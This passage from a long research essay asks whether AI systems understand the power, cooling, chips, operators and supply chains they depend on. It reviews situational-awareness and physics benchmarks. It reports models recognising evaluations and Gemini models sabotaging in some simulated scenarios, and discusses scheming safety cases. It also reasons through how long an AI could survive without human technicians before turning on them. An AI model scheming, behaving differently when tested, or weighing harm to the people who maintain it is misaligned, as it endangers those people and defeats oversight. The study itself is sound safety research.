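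Geiping notes that developers could give agents tools for querying the workings of their own models, but usually don't.

### Question-and-answer tests

The best-known test of this kind is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), from 2024. It has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories, including influence, introspection and deployment stages, according to TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a page that tracks scores on the test. The questions test whether a model can recognize its own writing, predict its own behavior, tell an evaluation from real use, and follow instructions that require it to know something about itself.

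In one question, the model has to choose which plan for persuading someone it could actually carry out, replying thoughtfully to the person's messages or relying on charm, wit and beauty. In another, it sees a passage and has to judge whether its answer would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities.

TakeoverBench uses a shorter version, SAD-mini, because the full test is expensive to run. Scores on it have roughly doubled:

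| Model | Release | SAD-mini score |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | November 2022 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 67% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 85% |

The list stops at Claude Opus 4.5, which is now a year old, so current models may well do better. Scores also rose less steadily than this selection suggests. GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 59%, slightly below GPT-4 from a year earlier, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored only 56%.

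Part of the improvement comes from what developers teach a model after its main training. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that in the original SAD results, models with only the main training beat chance on facts about their own situation, and models also trained to follow instructions did noticeably better. Developers have good reasons to teach a model its name, its maker and the fact that it has no body, but much less reason to teach it which substation it depends on.

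It is unclear how much of a SAD score reflects situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues note that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so SAD may partly measure general ability. A model may also have seen the questions before. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which uses SAD to study how models recognize evaluations, warns that apparent awareness could come from familiarity with benchmark data.

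These sources' descriptions of SAD hardly mention the physical support a model depends on. TakeoverBench's definition of situational awareness partly covers it, since it includes knowledge of server locations and of who has administrative access, but the categories it names concern the model's identity, behavior and stage of use. SAD has more than 12,000 questions, so a few may well concern hardware or electricity, but none of the sample questions described here involves power, cooling, chip supply or the people who run the machines. So although a score of 85% is good evidence that a model knows it is an AI without a body, it is very little evidence of whether the model knows what would stop it from running.

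Could a high score on one kind of self-knowledge stand in for the others? Geiping's results suggest that it couldn't. The models he trained to report on their internal states had gained a new and quite detailed form of self-knowledge, but their SAD scores fell slightly, from 42.4% to between 39.4% and 41.5%. (These come from a small model on a larger set of questions, so they aren't comparable with the SAD-mini scores.)

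*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) is broader. It covers 15 abilities with 14,381 test items, some of them adapted from SAD. The 18 models tested had overall scores from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. DeepSeek R1 did poorly on SAD-mini but scored 64.2 on this test, second among the models highlighted in the paper, so two tests of awareness can rank the same model very differently.

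One reason is that AwarenessBench uses the words differently. It puts a model's knowledge of itself under "self-awareness" and keeps "situational awareness" for knowledge of the environment, which it tests through four abilities:

- working out causes and effects in a written account
- recognizing when somebody is trying to misuse the model
- planning a series of actions, for example to rearrange colored blocks
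- judging whether the model is in training, evaluation or real use

The causal and planning items come closest to physical dependencies, but they concern other people's stories and imaginary blocks. The self-awareness items don't cover physical dependencies either. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that recognizing what is impossible for oneself is often a better sign of self-awareness than detailed self-knowledge, because a person need not know how many bones they have but should know that they can't fly to Mars. That is reasonable for a test inspired by research on consciousness. To understand its dependencies, though, a model would need knowledge more like a person's knowledge that they can't go without air, and none of the 15 abilities covers this.

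### Knowing when it is a test

Models have become good at recognizing when they are being evaluated, which is one kind of self-locating knowledge. In AwarenessBench's comparison with 36 people, the median model beat the human groups only at judging the stage of use. Newer models recognize evaluations without being asked. Fortune (2025) reports that during a somewhat clumsy test of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political views, the model replied, "I think you're testing me," and asked the evaluators to be honest about it.

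*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes similar behavior in simulated tasks where Google's Gemini models had opportunities for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of the scenarios. They sometimes correctly recognized a scenario as an evaluation, which usually made them act more safely but occasionally led them to misbehave.

These results show that models can apply general knowledge to their own case. But the tests give them the evidence they need. A model can recognise an evaluation because the evaluator's artificial wording is in its context and its training data includes a great deal about evaluations. It can't work out the fuel level in a generator's tank this way, because nothing in the conversation indicates it.

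Evaluation awareness would also complicate any test of dependencies. Suppose researchers built a simulated data center, told an agent that it was running there, and watched whether it protected the generators. If the agent destroyed them, it might not have known that it needed them, or it might have realized they weren't real.

Google DeepMind has been giving situational awareness a more formal place in its safety work. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a tracked capability level for "Stealth and Situational Awareness." According to the commentator thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro in its machine-learning research and misalignment tests but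 considered the model too inconsistent. Thezvi complains that the summary gave no details. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the gain was in situational awareness.

### Tests in which an agent has to act

An agent that can answer questions about its situation may still fail to use the answers. Each of DeepMind's eleven situational-awareness tests therefore runs a model as an agent on a Linux computer and gives it a task it can't complete until it discovers something about its own setup. DeepMind used the results in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

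The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person. The model did badly on tests of both, so DeepMind concluded that it almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm this way.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed this argument and counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness. In nine of them, the agent has to realize that it can't finish the task unless it changes a configuration file. Another involves repairing a broken tool, and the last involves finding information in logs.

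The reviewers also found that the tests mix awareness with other skills. An agent might understand its situation but give up too early, use its tools badly or fail to solve the practical problem. It might also choose not to act, or deliberately do badly because it recognizes the test. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they can't detect awareness that builds up through memory. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably find and remove hidden limits in tasks like these, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use.

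Uuk and colleagues rated the same tests much more highly. They scored 19 studies on whether each one measures the right thing, covers all of it and applies to the real world. DeepMind's was the only study to score well on two of the three, and it became their strongest evidence against situational awareness. But Barrett and colleagues looked at the tests one by one, and nine versions of one puzzle don't cover all of a skill that DeepMind divides into knowing facts, using them and seeking new ones. If the coverage score dropped by one grade, the study would go from strong evidence to weak under Uuk and colleagues' rules.

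Overall, they judged situational awareness "weakly implausible" in the models they considered, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. Of the eight dangerous properties they examined, this was the only one where the verdict could change from implausible to plausible depending on how strictly they scored the studies. Given the progress since then, the verdict is probably weak evidence about current models.

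DeepMind considers a low score on these tests reassuring, because a model that doesn't understand its situation will find it hard to scheme. Under the argument from dependence, the same score is bad news for anyone hoping that an AI will spare the people who maintain it, because the model might not know that it has anything to lose.

A model doesn't need situational awareness to do serious damage. In one scenario by Barrett and colleagues, a coding agent changes the settings of a live system, the changes pass the automatic checks, and a person approves them. The new settings then cause a cascading failure in Google's cloud service. The reviewers who assessed the scenario class situational awareness as helpful but not necessary. If the agent ran on that cloud service, it could take itself offline by mistake.

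None of DeepMind's tests, as the reviewers describe them, involves power, cooling, chips or operators. Their structure is still closer to what a test of dependencies would need than anything in SAD or AwarenessBench, because the agent has to notice that something in its surroundings limits what it can do, find it, and work out what would happen if it changed. A future test could keep this structure and replace the configuration file with a fuel gauge.

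### Four levels of knowing a dependency

It isn't enough to ask whether an AI knows about a dependency, because it could know about one in more or less useful detail. Suppose that an agent runs in a data center that draws 30 megawatts. The site has twelve diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, and enough fuel to carry the full load for 48 hours. The agent's knowledge of this backup supply could reach any of four levels:

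1. **Naming the dependency.** The site relies on diesel generators when the grid fails.
2. **Saying what happens if it fails.** If the grid and the generators are both down, the servers stop once the batteries are empty. The running copies lose their unsaved work, but the weights on disk survive.
3. **Saying when.** With the generators running, the site lasts 48 hours without a fuel delivery. If they don't start, the batteries may keep the servers on for a while, but liquid-cooled chips could still shut down within a minute if the pumps have no backup of their own.
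4. **Saying how much loss is survivable.** The site can lose two generators and still carry its full load.

The fourth answer takes a small calculation. If a site has N generators that each supply g megawatts, and it needs L megawatts in total, the number it can lose is

N − ⌈L/g⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 12 − 10 = 2. If a third generator fails, the remaining nine supply only 27 megawatts, and the operators have to shed 3 megawatts of load. What they shed then matters a great deal. If they switch off cooling, the site may overheat, as Zayo's data center did in 2012. If they switch off servers instead, the agent may be on one of them.

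The third and fourth levels also affect each other. The fuel in the example can supply 30 × 48 = 1,440 megawatt-hours, so cutting the load to 20 megawatts would make it last about 72 hours. An agent that knew only the 48-hour figure would underestimate how long the site could run at that load, but might overestimate it if a delivery was late and the tanks were half empty.

An agent that knows only that it runs in a data center will usually get the first two levels right, because most large data centers have backup generators and would stop without them in a power outage. The other two levels depend on figures for a particular site on a particular day. If two of a site's twelve generators are out for repair, the site can't lose another at full load, but its manual will still list twelve. An agent relying on the manual would give an outdated answer, and nothing in its training text would correct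 it.

The existing tests cover the lower levels thinly and the higher ones not at all:

| Level | Nearest existing test | Does it cover power, cooling, chips or operators? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the dependency | SAD, on what the model is; Izawa and colleagues, on how its weights are stored | Barely: how weights are stored affects how much memory the model needs |
| What happens if it fails | DeepMind's configuration tasks; causal questions in AwarenessBench | No: software limits and written accounts |
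| When | None of those above | No |
| How much loss is survivable | None of those above | No |

Physics benchmarks also cover part of the second level, though for objects in general rather than for the machines a model runs on.

The two missing levels, timing and quantity, matter most for whether dependence would restrain an AI, because an AI that thought data centers could run for ten years without technicians might see little reason to hold back. An agent's setup also tends to hide both kinds of fact from the agent.

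Researchers could test all four levels for a single site, because its operator knows the right answers. They could give an agent some working sensors and the site's documents, with one figure out of date, and see whether the agent checks it. The same test would be much harder to mark for AI systems as a whole, because Cotra and Lee's figure of tens of millions of people is only a guess. If an AI put the number at 50,000, an examiner could be fairly confident this was wrong, but nobody has worked out the correct answer.

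## How well AI systems reason about the physical world

An agent with complete and current documents about its data center would still have to work out what would happen if part of the site failed. This takes physical-world reasoning, which means predicting what real objects, machines and processes will do, including what happens if something changes. It draws on at least four abilities, and AI systems are much better at some of them than at others:

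- solving a stated problem, such as how long a tank of diesel will last at a known rate of use
- judging a scene, such as whether water from a leaking pipe will reach the servers
- choosing what to measure, such as realizing that the fuel level matters and going to check it
- predicting how a failure will spread, such as which power lines will overload if one of them goes down

### Stated problems

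*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the low scores AI systems had until recently received on advanced physics benchmarks were mostly due to faults in the tests. Physicists audited six well-known benchmarks for the paper. On four of these, they checked 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong on every attempt, and found that the model was really wrong on only 12. In the other cases, the question was ambiguous, the official answer was wrong, or the automatic marker had failed to recognize a correct answer. For example, one marker gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same value.

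After the physicists repaired or removed the faulty questions and corrected the marking, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. On CritPt, a set of research-level challenges, it rose from 32% to 87.5%. Its corrected averages on the six benchmarks ranged from 79% to 95%. Ansari and colleagues call this near-perfect accuracy, which is a little generous for the lowest scores. Removing questions also makes the scores before and after hard to compare exactly. Repairs to the questions explain only a small part of the gain on CritPt. The model scored 83% on the original wording of the 56 challenges the physicists audited, once they marked its answers against their own solutions.

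*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 50 unpublished problems collected from physicists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One asks about the disturbances that develop in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, and the expected solution involves simulating the flow in three dimensions. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 92%. Most agents scored only slightly lower when they couldn't search, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the models have memorized much of the literature.

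A model doesn't have to be large to do well on easier problems. In an updated table for *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4% and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with only 27 billion weights, scores 88.5%.

An agent that knew a site's fuel supply and power demand would therefore almost certainly calculate correctly how long the site could run. But most of the thinking goes into stating the problem this clearly. As Chandra and colleagues point out, physicists first have to build a theory, ask the right questions of it and turn those questions into calculations.

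Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining mistakes came from this earlier stage. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and in all four attempts the model applied a rule about the fragments' center of mass to the places where they landed. The fragments can land at different times, so the rule doesn't give the answer without a further assumption. An AI could make the same kind of mistake about its own hardware, for example by assuming that chips would last as long in an abandoned data center as in a well-maintained one.

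### Judging a scene

Children eventually learn that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change how much water there is. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 112 models that accept images have this kind of understanding. In 192 videos, somebody changed how something looked without changing its quantity, for example by pouring a liquid or spreading out a row of coins. In another 192 matching videos, the quantity did change. The models saw between 3 and 16 frames of each video and chose from three answers.

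Luo and colleagues tested 112 AI models on whether a quantity shown in a video had changed. The models scored between about 20% and 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Six people who answered a sample of the questions scored 98%. Most of the models tended to answer that the quantity was the same, whatever the video showed. As a result, models that did better when nothing had changed tended to do worse when something had, and 82 of the 112 got both videos in a matched pair right less than 10% of the time. Showing the models more frames didn't help. The models tested were from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the best current ones may do better.

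*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three versions of Gemini 4. Each question shows a drawing of a chain reaction involving things like ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, with several people standing or lying in the way. One of the people pushes a ball, and the model has to say who dies. The 854 drawings form 427 pairs, and the two drawings in each pair differ in a single measurement, by just enough to change whether one particular person survives.

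In one pair of drawings, a small ball drops into the bucket of a seesaw that has spikes hanging over a person. If the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes come down and kill the person. If it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the wrong outcome for both drawings. When Ferrara gave it the calculation that determines the outcome, but not the result, the model got both right.

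The table shows how often five of the models were right about the person whose fate differs between the two drawings in a pair, and how often they got everything right in both drawings. A model that gave the same answer for both drawings would score 50% on the first measure and zero on the second.

| Model | Deciding person, unaided | Deciding person, with the calculation | Both drawings, unaided | Both drawings, with the calculation |
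|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 81% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 80% | 39% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 85% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 88% | 13% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 51% | 76% | 1% | 15% |

Misreading the drawings explains little of this. On a smaller set of drawings, three Claude models gained at most 6 percentage points when they received exact coordinates as text instead of a picture. Pointing out the deciding step helped one model noticeably and the other two only a little. They mostly lacked the calculation and the numbers that go into it. Some of those numbers, such as the ball's speed when it reaches a ledge, don't appear in a still picture, so an unaided model has to estimate them from the stated rules.

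The models also had to answer without tools, and an agent that could write its own simulation would probably do better. Ferrara didn't test people, so it is unclear how hard the questions are for a human. The result still matters for dependencies, because whether a data center can carry its full load may also depend on a single generator. A model could give the same fluent account of a generator failure whether or not the data center could still carry that load.

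The models were also far too confident. In roughly two-thirds of the drawings, four Claude models put the deciding person's chance of dying at 80% or higher, or at 20% or lower, but these confident answers were right only about 60% of the time. An AI this confident about its own power supply would see little reason to check.

### Choosing what to measure

In *PhysMent*, Chan, Jha and colleagues (2026) had models find the numbers themselves. They built 105 scenes in a physics simulator and gave seven models 26 tools for pushing objects, reading their positions, moving time forward or adding something new to the scene. A model might have to find out which sphere is hollow or how much friction there is between two surfaces. It could run between 5 and 20 rounds of experiments before it had to answer.

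Scores ranged from 25% to 67%, depending on the model and the number of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 30% with five rounds to 67% with twenty, while GPT-5.5's stayed at about 50%. One group of scenes involved a single physical idea but required a series of measurements, each depending on the one before. Six of the seven models scored 25% or less on these scenes, and several did much better on scenes that combined more ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude that the models usually know the physics, and that their main problem is carrying out an investigation.

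In one scene, an agent had to find the angle at which an object would start to slide down a slope. It read off the slope's existing angle and submitted it, with three of its five rounds unused. An agent could make a similar mistake with its backup power by looking up the generators' rated output instead of testing whether they start.

The PhysMent scores are fairly rough. Some categories have only five scenes, and the automatic marker was so strict that Chan and colleagues identified 150 answers it had failed for reasons such as rounding or the wrong name for an object. Most of the models tested are also at least a generation old.

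*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) tests current agents on physics research projects. 42 physicists wrote its 56 tasks, drawing on their own research. An agent receives the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start of a project and has up to ten hours to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. It passes only if its numbers are right and its paper meets every requirement that the physicist who wrote the task considers essential.

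The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23%. Passing required a publishable paper, which is more than an AI would need to produce to understand its own cooling system. Claude Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 46% of its attempts, counting those where the paper fell short.

Physicists then read all 168 attempts from an earlier run of GPT-6 Astra and judged that nine attempts marked as failures should have passed. They found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of the failures and poor physical intuition in 34%, with some attempts showing both. An agent might check its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake. Or it might know every source of error in an experiment without seeing which one mattered most. Missing knowledge of physics was less common.

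### Reasoning under invented laws

Models have read a great deal of physics, so a correct answer may come from memory. In July 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tried to get around this by testing them in three worlds where the usual laws don't apply:

- In the easiest world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (F = mv, not F = ma). An object moves at full speed as soon as something pushes it and stops as soon as the push ends.
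- The next follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and a vacuum is impossible.
- In the hardest, which Zhang calls Decay World, every quantity that can be measured directly shrinks by 1% per second, with no friction or other cause.

Each model had to work out the rules from 10 to 12 everyday observations, without seeing these descriptions. In Decay World, one observation was that a weight on a spring, in a vacuum and on a perfectly smooth track, swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Others described a cooling cup, a spinning top and a marble in orbit.

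In each trial, the model proposed a set of rules, restated them precisely, used them to predict what would happen in new situations, and then reviewed its own work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model could see its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Zhang banned words such as "energy" and "friction" in Decay World to stop the models from falling back on familiar explanations. Two AI models marked the answers, and a human settled their disagreements.

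Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five trials in each world. Together they passed 6 of 15 trials in both the F = mv world and Aristotle's. Many of the failures came from the models falling back on real physics. Gemini, for example, reverted to F = ma in four of its five trials in the easiest world. However, none of the 45 numerical predictions in that world had the wrong direction or a ratio taken from ordinary physics.

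No trial passed in Decay World, where the models often failed to see that all four kinds of object decay at the same rate. Their 60 numerical predictions divide as follows:

| Prediction in Decay World | Number |
|---|---|
| Right direction and right ratio | 37 |
| Right direction, but a ratio taken from ordinary physics | 23 |
| Wrong direction | 0 |

The most common mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that decayed and to derive the others from it. For example, a moving object's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so if its energy falls to 0.99 of its value each second, its speed falls to only √0.99, or about 0.995, of its value. After 100 seconds the object would have 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 60%, of its original speed. The correct answer in Decay World is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

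The final review caught few of these errors. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained a mistake in the rules or predictions, and in 22 of them the model reported no mistakes.

### Why the size of a loss matters

Knowing only the direction of a change is enough to predict that losing technicians would be bad for a data center, but not whether the site could survive the loss. That also depends on timing and quantity, which are therefore separate levels of knowledge about a dependency.

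Suppose an AI could manage with 60% of its chips, and that without technicians it would lose 1% of the remaining chips each month. (This ignores pumps and other shared parts, which would probably fail sooner.) The number of months it has left, t, satisfies

0.99ᵗ = 0.6,

which gives about 51 months, or a little over four years. If the AI made the same kind of mistake as in Decay World and used a loss of 0.5% a month, it would expect to have 102 months, or eight and a half years. It would be right in both cases that the number of chips was falling. But if it needed six years to build robots that could do the repairs, it would wrongly conclude that it could do without the technicians.

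Zhang's result is only indirect evidence that an AI would get such calculations wrong. The models made errors because they used ordinary physics in worlds where it doesn't hold, but it does hold in a real data center. Each model also had only five trials in each world, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

The habit behind the errors could still cause trouble, because equipment doesn't always behave as general knowledge suggests. Data centers with dip-counting controls, like those in Virginia, stay on backup power after the grid recovers until somebody reconnects them. An agent could read about these controls in a manual and still make the usual assumption, that a site returns to the grid as soon as the grid recovers, when it worked out how long the diesel would last.

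### How failures spread

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried flows through other lines. If one of them overloads, it can fail too, and the failures can spread across the grid. *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (Biswas and Naeini, 2026) studied whether a language model could help predict how far such a cascade will go.

Researchers simulated 30,000 cascading failures on each of two standard test power grids, one with 186 lines and one with 411. Each cascade began with the failure of two lines. A program had to predict from the first four steps whether the share of lines that eventually failed would be small (up to 10%), medium (up to 30%), large (up to 60%) or very large. Always choosing the most common size would be right 44% of the time on either grid.

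The language model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, which received the power flow on each line as text. Biswas and Naeini compared it with several standard methods, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also built a graph network, a program built around a map of how the lines connect, and combined it with the language model. The first two columns of results below are F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. The last two show the share of correct predictions when a program trained on the smaller grid was applied to the larger one.

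| Method | Smaller grid | Larger grid | Moved to the larger grid | Moved, with 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Language model | 0.90–0.93 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Graph network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Graph network and language model | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Adding the language model improves the graph network by only about two points on a grid it was trained on. The language model is more useful on an unfamiliar grid, where the graph network does badly by itself, although a random forest does nearly as well there. The gain is clearest when the language model and graph network are combined using 1,000 examples from the new grid, which gives 83%, compared with 76% for the graph network alone.

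These results don't show how well a general-purpose model would predict a cascade from its own knowledge. The only language models Biswas and Naeini tested were ones they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on thousands of simulated cascades. DominoBench tested unaided models on chain reactions, but these involved rows of dominoes, which are very different from power grids.

An agent could run the same kind of simulation rather than predict the cascade unaided, if it had an accurate map of the grid and knew how much power each line was carrying. Biswas and Naeini mention existing systems, such as GridMind, that use language models to reason about possible failures and advise on running a grid.

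The agent would then need a simulation that includes the right causes. The one in this study uses a simplified calculation that leaves out voltage changes, and its lines fail only when they are overloaded. In the Virginia event of July 2026, the second group of data centers disconnected from the grid because the voltage had risen, which this kind of simulation could not have predicted, however well the agent used it. The simulation also leaves out failures that spread from the grid to other systems, such as the pumps and depots that supply diesel.

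### From test problems to an AI's own support

An AI would probably reason best about the parts of its support that engineers have already analyzed. Manuals and textbooks explain how to size a backup generator, how long a battery lasts and how quickly a server room heats up. An AI could use these much like the written-out calculation that helped so much in DominoBench. No manual explains how many people AI systems need in total, or how long chip production could stop before it became impossible to restart. For these slow, worldwide dependencies, an AI would have to decide what to calculate, and a mistake would be much harder to undo.

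An AI considering a drastic act would have some advantages over the models in these tests. It could spend months on the question, build simulations, ask experts and make several attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 27% of its attempts in FrontierPhysics, but it passed 45% of the tasks at least once in three tries. But more attempts only help if the AI can tell which answer is right, and the models in Zhang's study usually failed to notice their own mistakes.

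None of these tests includes questions about the machines a model runs on, so a high score doesn't show that the model would think to apply its knowledge of physics to itself. It's also unclear from a low score which way the model would err. An AI that overestimated how long its chips would last might act against humans too soon, while one that underestimated it would think it had more reason to keep the technicians alive than it really did.

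## What AI systems know about the economy that supports them

An AI system depends on the cooling pumps in its data center and on the companies that make parts for them. When a pump stops, the temperature rises within seconds and a sensor can record it. If a parts maker goes bankrupt, nothing in the data center changes, perhaps for years, so no instrument there would show that the system depends on that company.

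Economic dependencies are hard to see partly because they run through long chains of firms. A hosting company knows who sells it servers, but probably not who makes the chemicals for the factory that etches the chips. Most contracts are private, and outsiders know the terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX only because SpaceX had to publish a prospectus. Prices are easier to find, but customers can't tell from a price alone what caused it. If the rent for a GPU rises by 20%, the reason might be a chip shortage, expensive electricity or a competitor's large order.

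Backup suppliers are also hard to count. An operator can walk around a site and count generators, but two suppliers that look independent may both rely on a third company. Suppose an AI system runs at two hosting companies, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the only possible cause of failure is the collapse of a shared lender, which would make both companies fail, the chance of losing both is 5%, twenty times as high. An AI system could read both hosting contracts and still not know which figure was right.

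### Asking language models what AI would need

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, put the question of dependencies to language models directly. Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT which technologies AI and robots would need to last for a long time without human help. It answered with ten broad categories, including energy supply, self-repair, self-replication and resource acquisition. After more conversation, and with additions from his own knowledge, Yamakawa had a list of 21 technologies:

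- seven for hardware: self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing and replacement, spare parts, security, physical protection and self-replication
- three for resources: a lasting energy supply, efficient use of energy, and finding and processing materials
- two for perception: recognizing things and sensing the surroundings
- four methods of machine learning
- five for communication and cooperation, three of which concern ethics

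He then had the models rate how hard each technology would be to achieve, in steps of half a point:

| Level | State of the technology | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solutions already exist | Months to several years |
| 2 | Partial solutions exist | Several years to a decade |
| 3 | Some experiments have worked | A few decades |
| 4 | Solutions exist only in theory | Several decades to a century |
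| 5 | No known solution | Possibly over a century |

Each technology got four ratings, for different amounts of human support. With full support, people help on site. With remote support, they send resources or control equipment from a distance. The other two ratings were for AI systems working without people, one on Earth and one in space. For the space rating, the models were to assume that somebody had already solved the basic problems of building there.

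Yamakawa compared five sets of ratings, three from versions of ChatGPT and two from Google's Gemini. In four of the five, every technology was rated harder as human support decreased, and space was the hardest case. Self-replication, resource acquisition and ethics were rated the most difficult. The ratings implied that AI might need several decades to become self-sustaining with full human support.

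Even these four sets differed on how long AI systems on Earth would need without people. In two of them, many of the technologies would take a century or more. In the other two, everything except self-replication and ethics would take between several decades and a century. All these estimates are much longer than Cotra's forecast of ten years, and most are longer than Lee's fifty.

The second Gemini run reversed the order, making full human support the hardest case and space without people the easiest. Most technologies in the space case were rated 2.5. Yamakawa took this result seriously and suggested explanations, such as plentiful solar power, fewer causes of breakdown, and no human laws or competition for resources.

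A simpler explanation is that Gemini made a mistake. ChatGPT rated the technologies one at a time, but Gemini had to fill in a table of all 84 ratings at once, so mixing up the columns once could have reversed everything. An offer of human help also seems unlikely to make self-repair more difficult, since the AI systems could turn it down.

Two runs of Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether people make survival easier or harder for AI. An AI that relied on one such answer to decide whether it needed people might decide differently if it asked again. Yamakawa warns against trusting the ratings too much, though he thinks they may be about as credible as human predictions made without clear reasoning.

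The list of technologies is better evidence than the ratings that ChatGPT could name the physical dependencies of AI systems, although it was produced jointly, so not every item can be attributed to ChatGPT. The list has no entry for money, contracts or trade, partly because the question was about AI systems without people, which would have nobody to pay. But those systems would still need a way to divide scarce materials, such as copper, between factories. The closest item is the sharing of resources among AI systems, given as an example under ethics.

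The ratings measure how long a technology would take to develop, but an AI considering whether to harm people would need to know how long it could last without them. A model could correctly estimate that self-repair is thirty years away but be unable to estimate whether its data center would run for a week or a year without technicians.

The models Yamakawa used are several generations old, and one of them was not trained on events after September 2021. Repeating the study with current models would be inexpensive. It would be more useful if each model answered each question many times, to separate its usual answers from random variation, and if some of the questions were about the support it depends on now.

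### Skills that nobody has written down

Yamakawa's list mentions the expertise needed to run a chip factory only as part of one item. Cotra and Lee discussed it at much greater length in their debate. Lee asked what would happen if everyone who worked in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine, and he expects much of the economy is similar.

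Decades would be too long for AI systems whose chips wear out in five to seven years. Lee's example is also fairly optimistic, because it assumes billions of people are still alive to do the work.

Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating what the Taiwanese workers do would be profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could teach itself an unfamiliar job by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

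The replies differ in when the AI has to learn. Training on the work requires the workers to be there, so that somebody can record what they do and whether it succeeds. An AI trained this way might be able to do without them. Trial and error could begin after the workers were gone, but it would be slow. A batch of advanced chips takes months to pass through a factory, so the AI might wait that long to discover that one setting was wrong, while its existing chips continued to age.

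Lee doubted that automating the factories would be so profitable, because it might save the wages of some thousands of workers without making the machines run much faster. Collier, the moderator, pointed out that a shortage of trained people keeps hampering attempts to build chip factories in America. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable, but thought the hardest part might be moving unwritten knowledge from Taiwan to America. If so, the American factories are a small version of his thought experiment and support his view, since the knowledge is hard to move even while the experts are alive to answer questions.

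Collier also raised the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where training an AI for each job is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. This seems to be the weaker part of her argument about a sudden loss of people, because companies have a profit motive to teach AI the work of a chip engineer, but not necessarily the work of the person who maintains an obscure valve at a chemical plant.

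Unwritten skill also makes it harder for an AI to judge how much it depends on people. An AI learns mostly from text, and the text about chip factories covers only the parts of the process that somebody could explain. It can read that engineers have tacit knowledge, for instance in Cotra and Lee's debate, but this gives it little idea of how much they have. It might overestimate how much of the work it understands, and the workers may not be able to correct it, because people often don't know which of their habits matter.

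### A shop in an office

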